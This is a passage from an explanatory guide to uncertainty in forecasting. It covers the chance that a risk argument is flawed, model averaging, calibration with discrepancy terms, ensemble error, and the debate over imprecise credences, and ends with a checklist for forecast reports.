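Suppose physicists report that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability of a catastrophe if the physicists' argument is sound. The overall probability also has to cover the case where it isn't:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

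X means that the catastrophe happens, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". The physicists have supplied only P(X | A).

Suppose a reader finds the argument very solid and puts the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand. If there is a flaw, she puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand too. The second half of the formula is then one in a million. Adding the physicists' one in a billion barely changes it, so the overall probability is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

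The table shows how the same two doubts affect other reported probabilities.

| Reported probability | After allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in a thousand |
| 10% | 9.99% |

In a similar example from Ord and colleagues, the added risk raises a probability of 0.001% to 0.002%, but raises one of 10% only to 10.001%. The correction therefore matters mainly for tiny probabilities, and it is worth making only when the stakes are very high. They say an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves more thought, but the same extra chance of a house fire doesn't.

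The chance that an average scientific argument is wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. Medical journals retract about 6 papers in every 100,000. Researchers who analysed those retractions estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a minimum for the rate of serious error.

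Extra doubt about the model moves an estimate towards P(X | not A), which could be higher or lower than the reported figure. When the reported figure is one in a billion, almost any value of P(X | not A) is higher, so doubt usually raises the estimate. For the same reason, doubt usually lowers an estimate of 99.9999%.

Another objection is that the doubt never ends, because any supporting argument could be flawed too. Ord and colleagues accept this, but reply that a second, independent argument still reduces the doubt. If each of two independent arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million, and the probability of catastrophe in the example falls to about two in a billion. Much of that gain disappears if the arguments share a weakness. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that both rest on the same mistaken theory, the probability is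 about one in ten million.

They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reported probabilities at face value. The estimate is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. That is still 100 times the reported one in a billion.

The hardest number to defend is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. Nobody can measure it, and the overall probability is almost proportional to it. If the reader puts it at one in a million, the overall probability is two in a billion. If she puts it at one in ten, the overall probability is one in 10,000. A flaw in an argument for safety doesn't itself show danger, so she has to rely on what she would have believed without the argument. That is easy for some actions, such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that it won't destroy the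 world, but there is no known way for it to do so, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous.

### Theory, model and calculation

Judging whether a whole argument is sound is difficult, so Ord and colleagues split the question into three parts:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

T means that the background theory is adequate, M that the model built from it is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer might use Newton's theory of gravity. Her model would include the asteroid's position, speed and mass but leave out details such as its inner structure, and she would use it to calculate the asteroid's path. Newton's theory is not exactly true, but it is adequate if it is accurate enough for this prediction.

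Ord and colleagues think the usual division into model and parameter uncertainty is too crude for this purpose, because it leaves out failures of theory and mistakes in arithmetic. Arithmetic mistakes are common even when lives depend on the result. Studies suggest that hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Scientists probably do better, but Ord and colleagues think one error per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable estimate. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

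Their example of a failed model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. He calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its actual age. Nobody knew then that radioactive decay was producing heat underground.

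Historical cases like these show that each kind of failure happens, but not how often, because people remember spectacular failures and rarely count the calculations that turned out fine.

### Particle colliders

Some people have worried that a particle collider, which smashes particles together at close to the speed of light, might destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), near New York, raised fears about *strange matter*, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. A 1999 analysis using similar reasoning put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

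That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

The safety argument for the RHIC particle collider had a gap. It relied on the Earth's survival, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, is poor evidence of safety. Even if most planets were destroyed, all observers would be on the ones that survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, an even more reassuring limit than the original argument gave. This one case shows that a flawed argument can still have a correct conclusion.

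The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the larger machine that the physics laboratory CERN runs near Geneva, was that it could create a black hole. The legal scholar Eric Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the case for safety changed. By his account, physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two teams showed in 2001 that the LHC might. A CERN group concluded in 2003 that any black holes would quickly evaporate, but a pioneer of the theory of evaporation cast doubt on that the next year. CERN then commissioned more work, which led to a new argument in 2008.

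The 2008 argument had three layers:

- Several physical theories imply that small black holes evaporate.
- If they don't evaporate, the LHC's black holes could be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays are harmless only if black holes quickly lose their electric charge. That is unlikely for black holes that can't evaporate.
- If they do lose their charge, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

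Ord and colleagues praised this design because each layer still applies if the one before it fails, but they didn't think it settled the matter. Suppose people would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, P(X | not A) × P(not A) would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume that without a substantive argument, though they stressed that the numbers were illustrative.

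A physicist could reply that most flaws in the detailed argument would leave the basic cosmic-ray evidence intact, which is a reason to put P(X | not A) far below 0.15%. The strength of that reply depends on how independent the arguments are. Johnson points out that about half of the world's particle physicists do research at CERN, and that all five members of the 2008 safety group worked in its theory division. John Ellis, who worked on one of the safety reports, called the reviews a "foregone conclusion" because the cosmic-ray argument always settles the question. Johnson says none of this means the LHC is dangerous, but he argues that a very low calculated risk is almost meaningless when the chance of an error in the calculation is far larger.

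### Averaging over several models

The formula for a flawed argument puts every way of being wrong into one guess. Forecasters who can name the alternatives can instead run several models, give each one a weight, and combine the results. If model i has weight wᵢ, predicts mᵢ on average and has a standard deviation of sᵢ, and m is the weighted average of the predictions, the total variance is

sum of wᵢ × sᵢ² + sum of wᵢ × (mᵢ − m)²

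The first sum is the variance within the models and the second is the variance between them. A forecaster who picks a single model leaves out the variance between models.

Suppose the filter company can't decide whether to include word of mouth. One model predicts 60,000 sales and the other 120,000, each with a standard deviation of 10,000. If the company finds them equally plausible, the combined forecast has a mean of 90,000 and a standard deviation of about 31,600, more than three times that of either model. Nine tenths of the variance comes from the choice of model. The mean is a poor single guess because sales of about 90,000 are unlikely under both models.

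*Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) examines ten oil price models whose intervals all missed the actual price. In 1980, 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford University ran the models under 12 scenarios. In the scenario they treated as the plausible middle case, the models predicted an average of $39 a barrel for 1986, and the disagreement among them implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. By one estimate, governments and companies invested $500 billion based on such forecasts.

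Draper combined all 12 scenarios, giving the middle case a weight of 32% and each of the others 4% or 8%, depending on how many unusual things had to happen at once. He also added an error within each model, which the Stanford group had not estimated. The 90% range became $20 to $92. Differences between scenarios and differences between models each accounted for about 40% of the variance. The remaining 20% came from the error within each model and depends on Draper's assumption that a model's typical error was a quarter of its forecast.

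He concludes that $13 was "by no means out of the question" in his version, and that decision-makers who had seen it would have hedged more. But his figures give a price below $14 only a 1% chance. Averaging made the range much wider, but it also moved the average forecast further from the truth, from $39 to $46, because two of the scenarios had the oil-exporting countries suddenly cutting production and prices reaching $82 and $121.

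Draper's other example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31°F. None of the 23 earlier flights had taken off below 53°F, so estimating the danger meant extending a curve far beyond the data. He fitted six models to the earlier flights and weighted them by how well they fitted, with a penalty for extra parameters.

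| What the risk depends on | Chance of seal erosion in each joint at 31°F | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, complementary log-log curve | 97% | 28.2% |
| Temperature, logistic curve | 90% | 28.6% |
| Temperature, probit curve | 85% | 30.0% |
| Temperature and test pressure | 88% | 6.4% |
| Temperature and its square | 54% | 6.3% |
| Neither (no effect of temperature) | 5% | 0.5% |

The first five models gave almost identical results for the temperatures at which shuttles had flown, and their results differed only in the cold. An earlier analysis using only the logistic curve had put the chance of erosion between 50% and 100%. Combining the models widened the range to between 33% and 100%, which did not change the conclusion that the launch was too dangerous. The data gave almost no weight to the model in which temperature made no difference, though some of those involved in the decision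 had believed this.

Model averaging covers only the models on the list. A model that starts with a weight of zero keeps it, whatever the data, and the weights add up to 100% even if every model is wrong. Listing every possibility is impractical, since a fully general model of a sequence of ten yes-or-no outcomes would need 1,023 parameters. Draper recommends adding plausible models that would give a noticeably different answer. He considers reserving some probability for "other", which would have included the 1973 oil embargo before it happened, but sees no way to decide how much to reserve or where to put it. Ord and colleagues have the same difficulty with P(X | not A).

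### A term for the gap between model and reality

Engineers and scientists often have one detailed computer model and some measurements of the real thing. They *calibrate* the model by adjusting its unknown parameters until its results match the measurements. In 2001, the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed adding a term for the model's own error:

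measurement = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here f is the model, x the known conditions, θ the unknown parameters and ε the measurement error. The *discrepancy* δ(x) is the gap between the model and reality, which can vary with the conditions. Because this gap is unknown, the method starts with a prior for it, typically that it varies smoothly with x and is as likely to be positive as negative.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) shows why the term is necessary, using a simple machine that turns effort into work. In the model, work equals efficiency times effort. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction makes the real machine fall further below the model's prediction as effort increases. The table shows what happens if someone ignores the friction and estimates the efficiency from measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4.

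| Number of measurements | Estimated efficiency (the truth is 0.65) |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 ± 0.029 |
| 31 | 0.570 ± 0.017 |
| 91 | 0.571 ± 0.012 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 ± 0 |

When a model's structure is wrong, more data make the analyst surer of a wrong answer. The general reason, according to *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025), is that calibration still forces the model to fit the data.

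Predictions outside the range of the data can be much worse. In another of O'Hagan's examples, an object heats up in a hot liquid and then cools as the liquid does. A slightly wrong model, fitted to 91 measurements from the early heating, predicted a peak temperature of 19.4 ± 1.6, but the real peak was 12.2.

With a discrepancy term, predictions within the range of the data become accurate and improve with more measurements, but the estimate of the machine's efficiency does not. At an effort of 2, the real machine produces 1.18 units of work. An efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.12 gives exactly this output, and so does an efficiency of 0.55 with a discrepancy of +0.08. For any efficiency, some discrepancy curve fits all the measurements, so even unlimited data would determine only the sum of the model's output and the discrepancy. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling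 for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), the prior for the discrepancy can therefore affect the parameter estimates however much data researchers collect.

This is an identification problem, like that of the voters who didn't respond to the 2024 poll, and it also calls for outside knowledge. O'Hagan knew that friction is negligible at very low effort and holds the machine back more as effort increases. Building that into the prior should have improved the estimates, and he says the same kind of knowledge is crucial for predictions beyond the data. Measuring several outputs, or the same output under several conditions, can also help separate the two parts.

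Researchers are now looking for assumptions that separate the parts more generally. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) requires the average discrepancy over chosen ranges of conditions to equal a value fixed in advance, zero by default. In a test on the mirrors used to make advanced computer chips, the method predicted behaviour at temperatures far above those in the data better than existing methods did. But the fixed value is a premise, and it can be wrong. Friction always lowers the output of O'Hagan's machine, so its average discrepancy isn't zero. Assuming it was zero over efforts from 0 to 4 would put the efficiency at about 0.57, almost the same wrong answer as before.

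The filter company can't use a discrepancy term at all before the launch, because it has no sales to compare with its model.

### Running a slightly wrong model many times

Some systems are so sensitive that a tiny difference at the start leads to a completely different outcome. In one example, the fish in a pond follow the rule

next week's population = 4 × p × (1 − p)

where p is this week's population as a share of the most the pond can hold. If the pond starts 30% full, it is about 45% full after eight weeks. If it starts 30.1% full, it is about 72% full.

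Forecasters account for uncertainty about the starting point by running the model many times from slightly different starting points. The collection of runs is called an *ensemble*, and the share of runs that produce an outcome is used as the probability of that outcome. Bradley, Frigg and colleagues tested this method in *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting* by simulating a bookmaker who used 1,024 runs to set odds on a fish population. When the bookmaker's model was exactly right, gamblers couldn't make large, consistent profits, because the ensemble had captured the uncertainty about the starting point.

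They then changed the real pond slightly, so that the model was wrong by at most 0.005 in any one week. After eight weeks, the pond was less than half full in almost all the bookmaker's runs, but more than half full in almost all the runs of the true rule. Gamblers who knew no more than the bookmaker quickly got rich. Rerunning the model had not revealed the error, because every run contained it. Across 2,047 sets of starting points, the bookmaker's runs and the true rule's runs diverged dramatically in about a third of cases, diverged less dramatically in another third, and stayed close in the rest.

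Bradley, Frigg and colleagues conclude that people should not base decisions on a model's probabilities if the model is non-linear and even slightly wrong, because people can't tell in advance when those probabilities will be misleading. They apply this conclusion to British climate projections, which gave a 50% probability that rainfall in London would fall by 20% to 30% by 2080.

Some critics reply that forecasters care only about the short term, before the errors have had time to grow. Another reply is that they should care only about the long term, since the two sets of runs in the pond look alike again after about 16 weeks. Bradley, Frigg and colleagues answer that a prediction for 2080 is probably not short-term, and that a changing climate has no stable long-run pattern for a model to match. Critics also say that little can be learned about a climate model from a one-line rule for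 fish. Bradley, Frigg and colleagues respond that climate models have worse errors than the pond model, with grid squares about 100 km wide and some islands missing. They admit that they have no conclusive argument on this point, and put the burden of proof on those who trust the models.

The pond shows that a tiny structural error can ruin an ensemble, but not how often this happens in real models. Weather forecasters are well calibrated partly because they don't rely on raw ensembles. They commonly correct them using the errors of past forecasts, as Krüger and Plett (2024) note in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*. That works for tomorrow's rain, but nobody has a record of errors in 60-year climate forecasts. Climate researchers have allowed for structural error in other ways, including discrepancy terms, which bring back the problem of choosing a prior.

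### Intervals from past errors

Forecasters with a long record can skip the question of why their models fail and measure how far off they have been. If σ is the square root of the average squared error of past forecasts made equally far ahead, the usual interval is

forecast ± k × σ

where k is 1.96 for a 95% interval if the errors follow the bell curve. Past errors include the effects of wrong models, bad judgement and late data, so the interval covers structural uncertainty without anyone having to describe it. The errors must come from real forecasts or from data that the model had not seen, because errors on the data used to fit the model are usually too small. Chatfield describes a method from 1971 that handles this by fitting a model to the early part of a series, forecasting the next values, and then repeating the process with one more observation each time. Its inventors read the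 interval directly from the observed errors, so they didn't need to assume a bell curve.

Krüger and Plett apply the idea to economic growth. Forecasts for a given year become more accurate as the year goes on, but institutions typically publish them without a margin of error. The German data contain 1,307 past forecast errors at 525 different distances from the end of the target year. Because that is only about 2.5 errors per distance, Krüger and Plett pool forecasts made at similar distances and assume that errors tend to grow with distance and then level off.

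Suppose a forecaster says in mid-September that the German economy will grow by 2.1% this year and 1.7% next year. Krüger and Plett's results suggest 80% intervals of about ±0.35 percentage points for this year and ±2 for next year. The two forecasts look equally certain in a newspaper, but the second interval is more than five times as wide and includes a shrinking economy. When Krüger and Plett tested their intervals on years they had held back, the intervals contained the actual growth rate about as often as they should, and for the United States they clearly beat those of professional economists.

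The 1,307 errors provide less evidence than the same number of independent errors would, because the German data cover only about 32 years and forecasts for the same year tend to be wrong together. To make the most of so few years, Krüger and Plett assume that the distribution of errors at a given distance doesn't change over time.

That assumption is the weak point of the approach, because a shock like the 1973 oil crisis or the 1990 Gulf War can suddenly make it false. Suppose a forecaster's errors have had a standard deviation of 1 point for ten years, and a crisis raises it to 3. Her 95% interval would then contain the outcome only about 49% of the time. The interval would also widen slowly. If her first forecast after the change missed by 3 points, adding that error to the other ten would raise her estimate of the standard deviation only from 1 to about 1.3.

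Glocker and Kaniovski (2025), in *Enhancing Macroeconomic Forecasts with Uncertainty-Informed Intervals*, try to make the interval respond sooner. The Austrian Institute of Economic Research has asked firms since 1996 how easy it is to predict their own business situation. Glocker and Kaniovski use the answers as a measure of uncertainty, u, and replace the fixed interval with

forecast ± k × √(σ² + b × (u − average u))

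The number b measures how much larger the squared errors have been when firms felt less certain. The estimate of b comes from 192 forecast errors between 1996 and 2019, and uncertainty measures explained a significant part of the variation in those errors. The interval widens when firms are unusually unsure and narrows when they are confident. This helps when firms can see trouble coming, but if a shock arrives without warning, the interval will have its ordinary width, or a narrower one if firms were confident.

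## Should a forecaster report one number or a range?

Next year's economic growth will eventually be measured, so a forecaster can check a range for it against the result. The probability of an event is never measured, because the event either happens or doesn't, so it is less clear what a range around a probability means or whether a forecaster should give one.

Compare two forecasts of 50%. One is that a coin will land heads, and the forecaster's belief is worth 100 past tosses, half of them heads. The other is that a light will come on when someone presses the button on a sealed machine that nobody understands. Here the forecaster treats every long-run success rate from 0% to 100% as equally probable, which has the same effect as having seen one success and one failure. Both beliefs follow the same updating rule:

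new probability = (earlier successes + new successes) ÷ (earlier trials + new trials)

| Successes in a row | Tested coin | Unknown machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 75% |
| 3 | 51.5% | 80% |

The two forecasts are equally good for a bet on the next toss or press, because the chance of a single event depends only on the average of its possible probabilities. But someone who hears only "50%" can't tell that one forecast would barely change after three successes while the other would rise by 30 points.

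### Betting needs one number

Some people think a single number is enough. If a ticket pays €100 when the light comes on, a forecaster who would buy it for €49 but not for €51 is acting on a probability of about 50%, whether or not she says so.

But she could also set two prices, buying the ticket below €20, selling it above €80 and doing nothing in between, as currency dealers do on a smaller scale. Her range is then the gap between the prices. This works as long as she can decline to bet. The warehouse owner who can't decide about the flood wall ends up without one, which is the same as betting that there will be no flood.

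### A number with its resilience

The *resilience* of a probability is how little it changes when new evidence arrives. One more toss would move the forecast for the coin by half a percentage point, and one more press would move the forecast for the machine by 17 points.

Lewis (2020) argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that forecasters should report a precise estimate along with its resilience, meaning how much further work would probably change it. Forecasters often round a rough 12% to 10% to avoid seeming overconfident. Lewis objects that this changes the estimate without telling readers how uncertain it is, since "10%" could also be an exact figure. If the rounded number is then multiplied through a longer calculation, the result will be a sixth too low. He would instead report 12% and add that another five hours of work would probably move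 it by 6 points.

He also suggests giving a range for what a better forecaster would say. For example, someone could be 95% sure that the median answer of a group of superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting tournaments) would be between 0% and 45%. This avoids having to say what the "true" probability was, which is hard even in hindsight.

Tests on forecasters' records support part of this. According to Lewis, sorting forecasts into seven broad groups worsens everyone's Brier score, while rounding to the nearest ten percentage points measurably hurts only superforecasters. He thinks rounding hurts other forecasters too, but too little for the tests to detect. That is plausible, but he accepts that even with seven groups a typical forecaster's score worsens by only about 1%. The records also come from questions that resolved within a reasonable time. The online essay *Should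 you go with your best guess?* argues that forecasting records don't settle how precise a credence should be, especially on unfamiliar subjects.

A forecaster can check her claim about an estimate's resilience by doing five more hours of work and seeing how far the estimate moves. She should not expect it to move in a particular direction. If her estimate is 12% and she thinks more work would probably raise it to 18%, with no offsetting chance of lowering it, she should raise it now.

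A forecaster who says how resilient an estimate is also has to say what evidence it is resilient to. Five more hours of reading would hardly change an expert's estimate of how often life begins, because she has already read most of what exists, but the discovery of microbes on Titan would change it enormously. An estimate can be stable simply because nobody can get more evidence, so its stability is a reason to trust it only if the evidence is already plentiful.

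### Credences that are ranges

Some philosophers go further and say that the credence itself should be a range when the evidence is thin. In this view, even a clever forecaster would be wrong to have a credence of exactly 50% for the machine, because nothing she knows supports 50% over 40%.

James Joyce's 2010 defence of this view represents a person's beliefs by an imaginary *credal committee*, whose members each hold precise probabilities that the evidence allows. The person has a definite belief where all the members agree, and where they disagree her credence is the range of their probabilities. When new evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes' rule.

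Suppose three members of a group put the chance that pressing a button turns on a light at 20%, 50% and 80%, and each gives their estimate as much weight as two past presses. After the light comes on three times in three presses, their estimates rise to 68%, 80% and 92%. The range has moved up and narrowed from 60 points to 24, so reporting it shows whether the evidence raised or lowered the estimates and how much doubt is left.

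Ranges can also explain a common pattern in how people bet. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse. Both choices make sense if the chance of blue is treated as a range from zero to two thirds and the person prefers known chances. Resilience can't explain them, because a resilient 50% and a fragile 50% are worth the same in a single bet. But people may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn, and some experiments find the pattern less common than its fame suggests.

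Reporting a range is less controversial when the correlation between events is unknown. If one event has a 60% chance and another has a 70% chance, the chance that both happen is between 30% and 60%. Multiplying them to get 42% assumes the events are independent, so someone with no idea how they are related has a good reason to report the range.

A range can be too wide to learn from. Suppose a machine either lights up every time or lights up at random half the time. If it lights up three times in a row, the odds of "every time" are multiplied by eight. A starting probability of 50% rises to 89%, but one in a million rises to only eight in a million. A range that starts at 10% to 90% becomes 47% to 99%. A range that includes every probability between 0% and 100% stays that wide however much evidence arrives, because any final probability can be reached from some starting probability in the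 range. So a forecaster who wants to learn anything has to exclude the extremes, and her choice of limits is a premise.

The width of a range doesn't measure how much evidence there is. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can leave a wide range even though both supplied evidence. Carr (2019) defends replacing the range with a single credence, plus uncertainty about which credence the evidence supports.

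### Elga's two bets

The best-known argument against ranges comes from the philosopher Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. Someone offers two bets on a claim H, one straight after the other, and explains both in advance:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. If your credence in H is p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars to you and bet B is worth 25p − 10.
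2. A is therefore worth taking if p is below 60%, and B if p is above 40%. Whatever p is, you should take at least one.
3. Suppose your credence is a range from 10% to 80%. A is then worth between −$5 and $12.50, and B between −$7.50 and $10. Neither is clearly good or clearly bad, so it seems reasonable to refuse either.
4. If you refuse both, you get nothing. Taking both would have earned you $5 whatever happened.

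Elga says no perfectly rational person would refuse both bets, so anyone who defends ranges needs a rule that forbids it. One rule is to bet according to the middle of your range, 45%, but then you might as well have had a credence of 45% all along. Another is to narrow your range to 60–80% after refusing A, which would make you accept B. Elga replies that, by the same rule, choosing a raincoat would make you more confident that it will rain, though you have learned nothing about the weather. A third is to plan to take B if you refuse A. But the money at stake in B is the same whether or not anyone offered you A, so he sees no reason why refusing A should matter to someone who cares only about money.

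In his errata, Elga (2012) accepts that he had missed a rule that his argument doesn't rule out, which is to always pick the option with the best worst case. If someone following this rule takes A, she will take B as well, because together they guarantee $5. If she refuses A, she will refuse B, because its worst case is a loss. She can foresee this, so she takes A. However, the rule sometimes makes people pay to avoid relevant information.

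Other replies reject the demand for a single number. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga assumes too much about how successive choices must fit together, and that someone with a range can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Lennertz develops the idea in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* that a person can believe a range but adopt one number from it when she has to act.

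Elga's argument is a good reason not to use a wide range to judge decisions one at a time. A company that turns down two investments because each looks uncertain may miss that one would pay off if the other lost money. The argument is a weaker reason against reporting a range, because the person who reports a forecast often isn't the one who acts on it.

### When learning widens a range

Roger White's objection, also from 2010, concerns evidence. Someone picks a claim you know nothing about and writes "true" on one side of a fair coin and "false" on the other, putting the correct answer on the heads side. He has painted the coin so you can't see which side is heads. He tosses it, and it lands with "true" facing up.

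Before the toss, your credence in heads was 50% and your credence in the claim was 0% to 100%. Now you know that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so the two credences must be equal. You have learned nothing about whether the claim is true, so your credence in heads widens to 0% to 100%. The same would have happened if "false" had come up, so you could have known beforehand that looking at the coin would make you give up a well-founded 50%. White considers this absurd, partly because it breaks the *reflection principle*, which says that your credence now should match the one you expect to hold later.

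Joyce replied that the two wide ranges are different beliefs. A committee member who thinks the claim is 90% likely puts heads at 90% if "true" comes up and at 10% if "false" comes up. The two results are equally probable, so her average is still 50% and she has broken no rule. The same holds for every other member, and only the range as a whole looks odd.

Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that differences in surrounding beliefs can't defend Joyce's view. He imagines a man who is 30% confident that Amanda came to his party. The man knows that a friend will tell him one of two things tomorrow, and that either would raise his confidence to 50%. Topey thinks the man should move to 50% today, even though his other beliefs will depend on what the friend tells him. Eva and Stern find in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that other theories also allow people to lose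 opinions as they gain evidence, so the problem may not be specific to ranges.

Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but a forecaster can use ranges without taking a side. She can report a range based on the premises she is willing to defend, and explain separately which evidence would change it.

### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, keeps the two questions apart. Its authors describe the probability of an outcome with a *likelihood* scale:

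| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

A separate *confidence* scale runs from very low to very high. Confidence depends on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far the sources agree. Heads and the machine's light are both "about as likely as not", but confidence would be very high for the coin and very low for the machine. The panel advises authors to give a likelihood mainly when their confidence is high, so it would probably advise against giving one for the machine.

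Readers often misunderstand the words that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses for probabilities. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked Americans what probabilities they thought sentences from the panel's reports conveyed. The answers differed from the official meanings even when people could look those meanings up, and they varied with people's views on climate change. Readers commonly take "very likely" to mean 65% to 75%, although the panel means at least 90%. A later study by Budescu's group found that readers in all 24 countries it covered interpreted the words as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Putting the numbers next to the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought people's interpretations closer to the panel's meaning.

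These experiments tested members of the public, and government officials who use the reports regularly may do better. But printing the number takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to leave it out. The confidence scale has a different weakness, which is that "medium confidence" doesn't show whether new evidence might move an estimate by 2 points or by 30. A statement of resilience gives readers that information.

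Study results are mixed on whether admitting uncertainty makes people trust a forecast more or less. Manski argues that scientists should be honest about what they don't know if they want people to trust what they do know.

### Choosing with a range

A range alone doesn't determine a decision. Suppose the filter company thinks the chance of high demand is between 20% and 80%, and must choose between a large production run, a small one and no launch. The profits are in thousands of euros.

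| Option | Profit if demand is high | Profit if demand is low | Expected profit at 50% | Lowest expected profit in the range | Largest regret in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large run | 100 | −70 | 15 | −36 | 36 |
| Small run | 50 | −25 | 12.5 | −10 | 31 |
| No launch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66 |

*Expected value with one weighting* turns the range into a single probability. If the company weights every value in the range equally, it gets 50% and chooses the large run. This choice depends heavily on the weighting, because the company should not launch if the probability is below about 33%, should choose the small run if it is between 33% and 47%, and should choose the large run if it is above 47%.

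The *best worst case* rule, which economists call maximin, picks the option whose lowest expected profit is highest, so the company doesn't launch. The rule uses only the bottom of the range, so it would give the same answer if the top were 99%.

*Regret* is the gap between what an option earns and what the best option would have earned at the same probability. If the chance of high demand is 80%, the large run has an expected profit of 66, so the regret from not launching is 66. The small run has the smallest maximum regret, at 31. Manski favours choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret because it is never very far from the best, whatever the truth turns out to be. He also shows that a planner who uses this rule to choose between two uncertain treatments will give each treatment to some people. The company could do something similar if it can scale down the large run and its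 profits in proportion. Making 65% of the large run would cut the maximum regret to about 23.

The regret rule is also awkward because adding an option that the company rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose someone suggests an enormous run that would earn 160 if demand is high and lose 200 if it is low. The company would never choose it, because its maximum regret is 128. But at an 80% chance of high demand, the enormous run has a higher expected profit than the other options, which increases their regret at that probability. The small run's maximum regret rises to 53 while the large run's stays at 36, so the company switches from the small run to the large one.

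None of the rules is right for every case. A company that would go bankrupt after one bad year has a good reason to plan for the worst case, while one that makes many such decisions can reasonably use expected value. If the range were 50% to 80%, the large run would be best at every value in it, so all three rules would lead to the same choice, as in the break-even test. A forecaster who reports only "50%" in effect chooses the large run without showing that the choice depended on a weighting.

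### What a forecast report should list

The examples come from the filter forecast.

- **The exact question.** The forecast is for filters sold next year in a country where one million households own a coffee machine.
- **The best estimate, without extra rounding.** The estimate is 60,000, and the report should specify whether that is a mean, a median or a single most likely value.
- **Measured inputs, with their sampling error.** Of 1,000 households that answered, 20% said they would buy, plus or minus 2.5 points.
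- **Guessed inputs, with who guessed them and why.** The marketing director put the share who follow through at 30%, and thinks it could be 10% to 50%. The company has no purchase data behind either figure.
- **Premises about who or what is missing from the data.** The estimate assumes that the 1,500 silent households resemble those that answered.
- **Premises about the form of the model, with the result under an alternative.** The formula leaves out word of mouth, which could double sales to 120,000.
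- **Which errors might go wrong together.** An optimistic director may have overestimated both the follow-through and the strength of word of mouth.
- **The full range, and what it assumes.** Sales could be anywhere from 17,500 to 225,000 if the silent households are like the others, and from 8,000 to 680,000 if they could be completely different.
- **The chance that something else is wrong.** The report should name what the range leaves out, such as a cheaper rival in March, and give a rough probability for it if anyone can defend one.
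- **The track record.** The company has never launched this product, so nobody knows the coverage of its ranges.
- **Resilience, with the evidence that would change the estimate.** A trial sale in one town might move the 30% by 10 points in either direction, while 9,000 more interviews would hardly move the forecast.
- **The decision threshold.** If the company breaks even at 15,000 filters, the case for launching depends mostly on the silent households. At 50,000, it depends on the director's guess as well.

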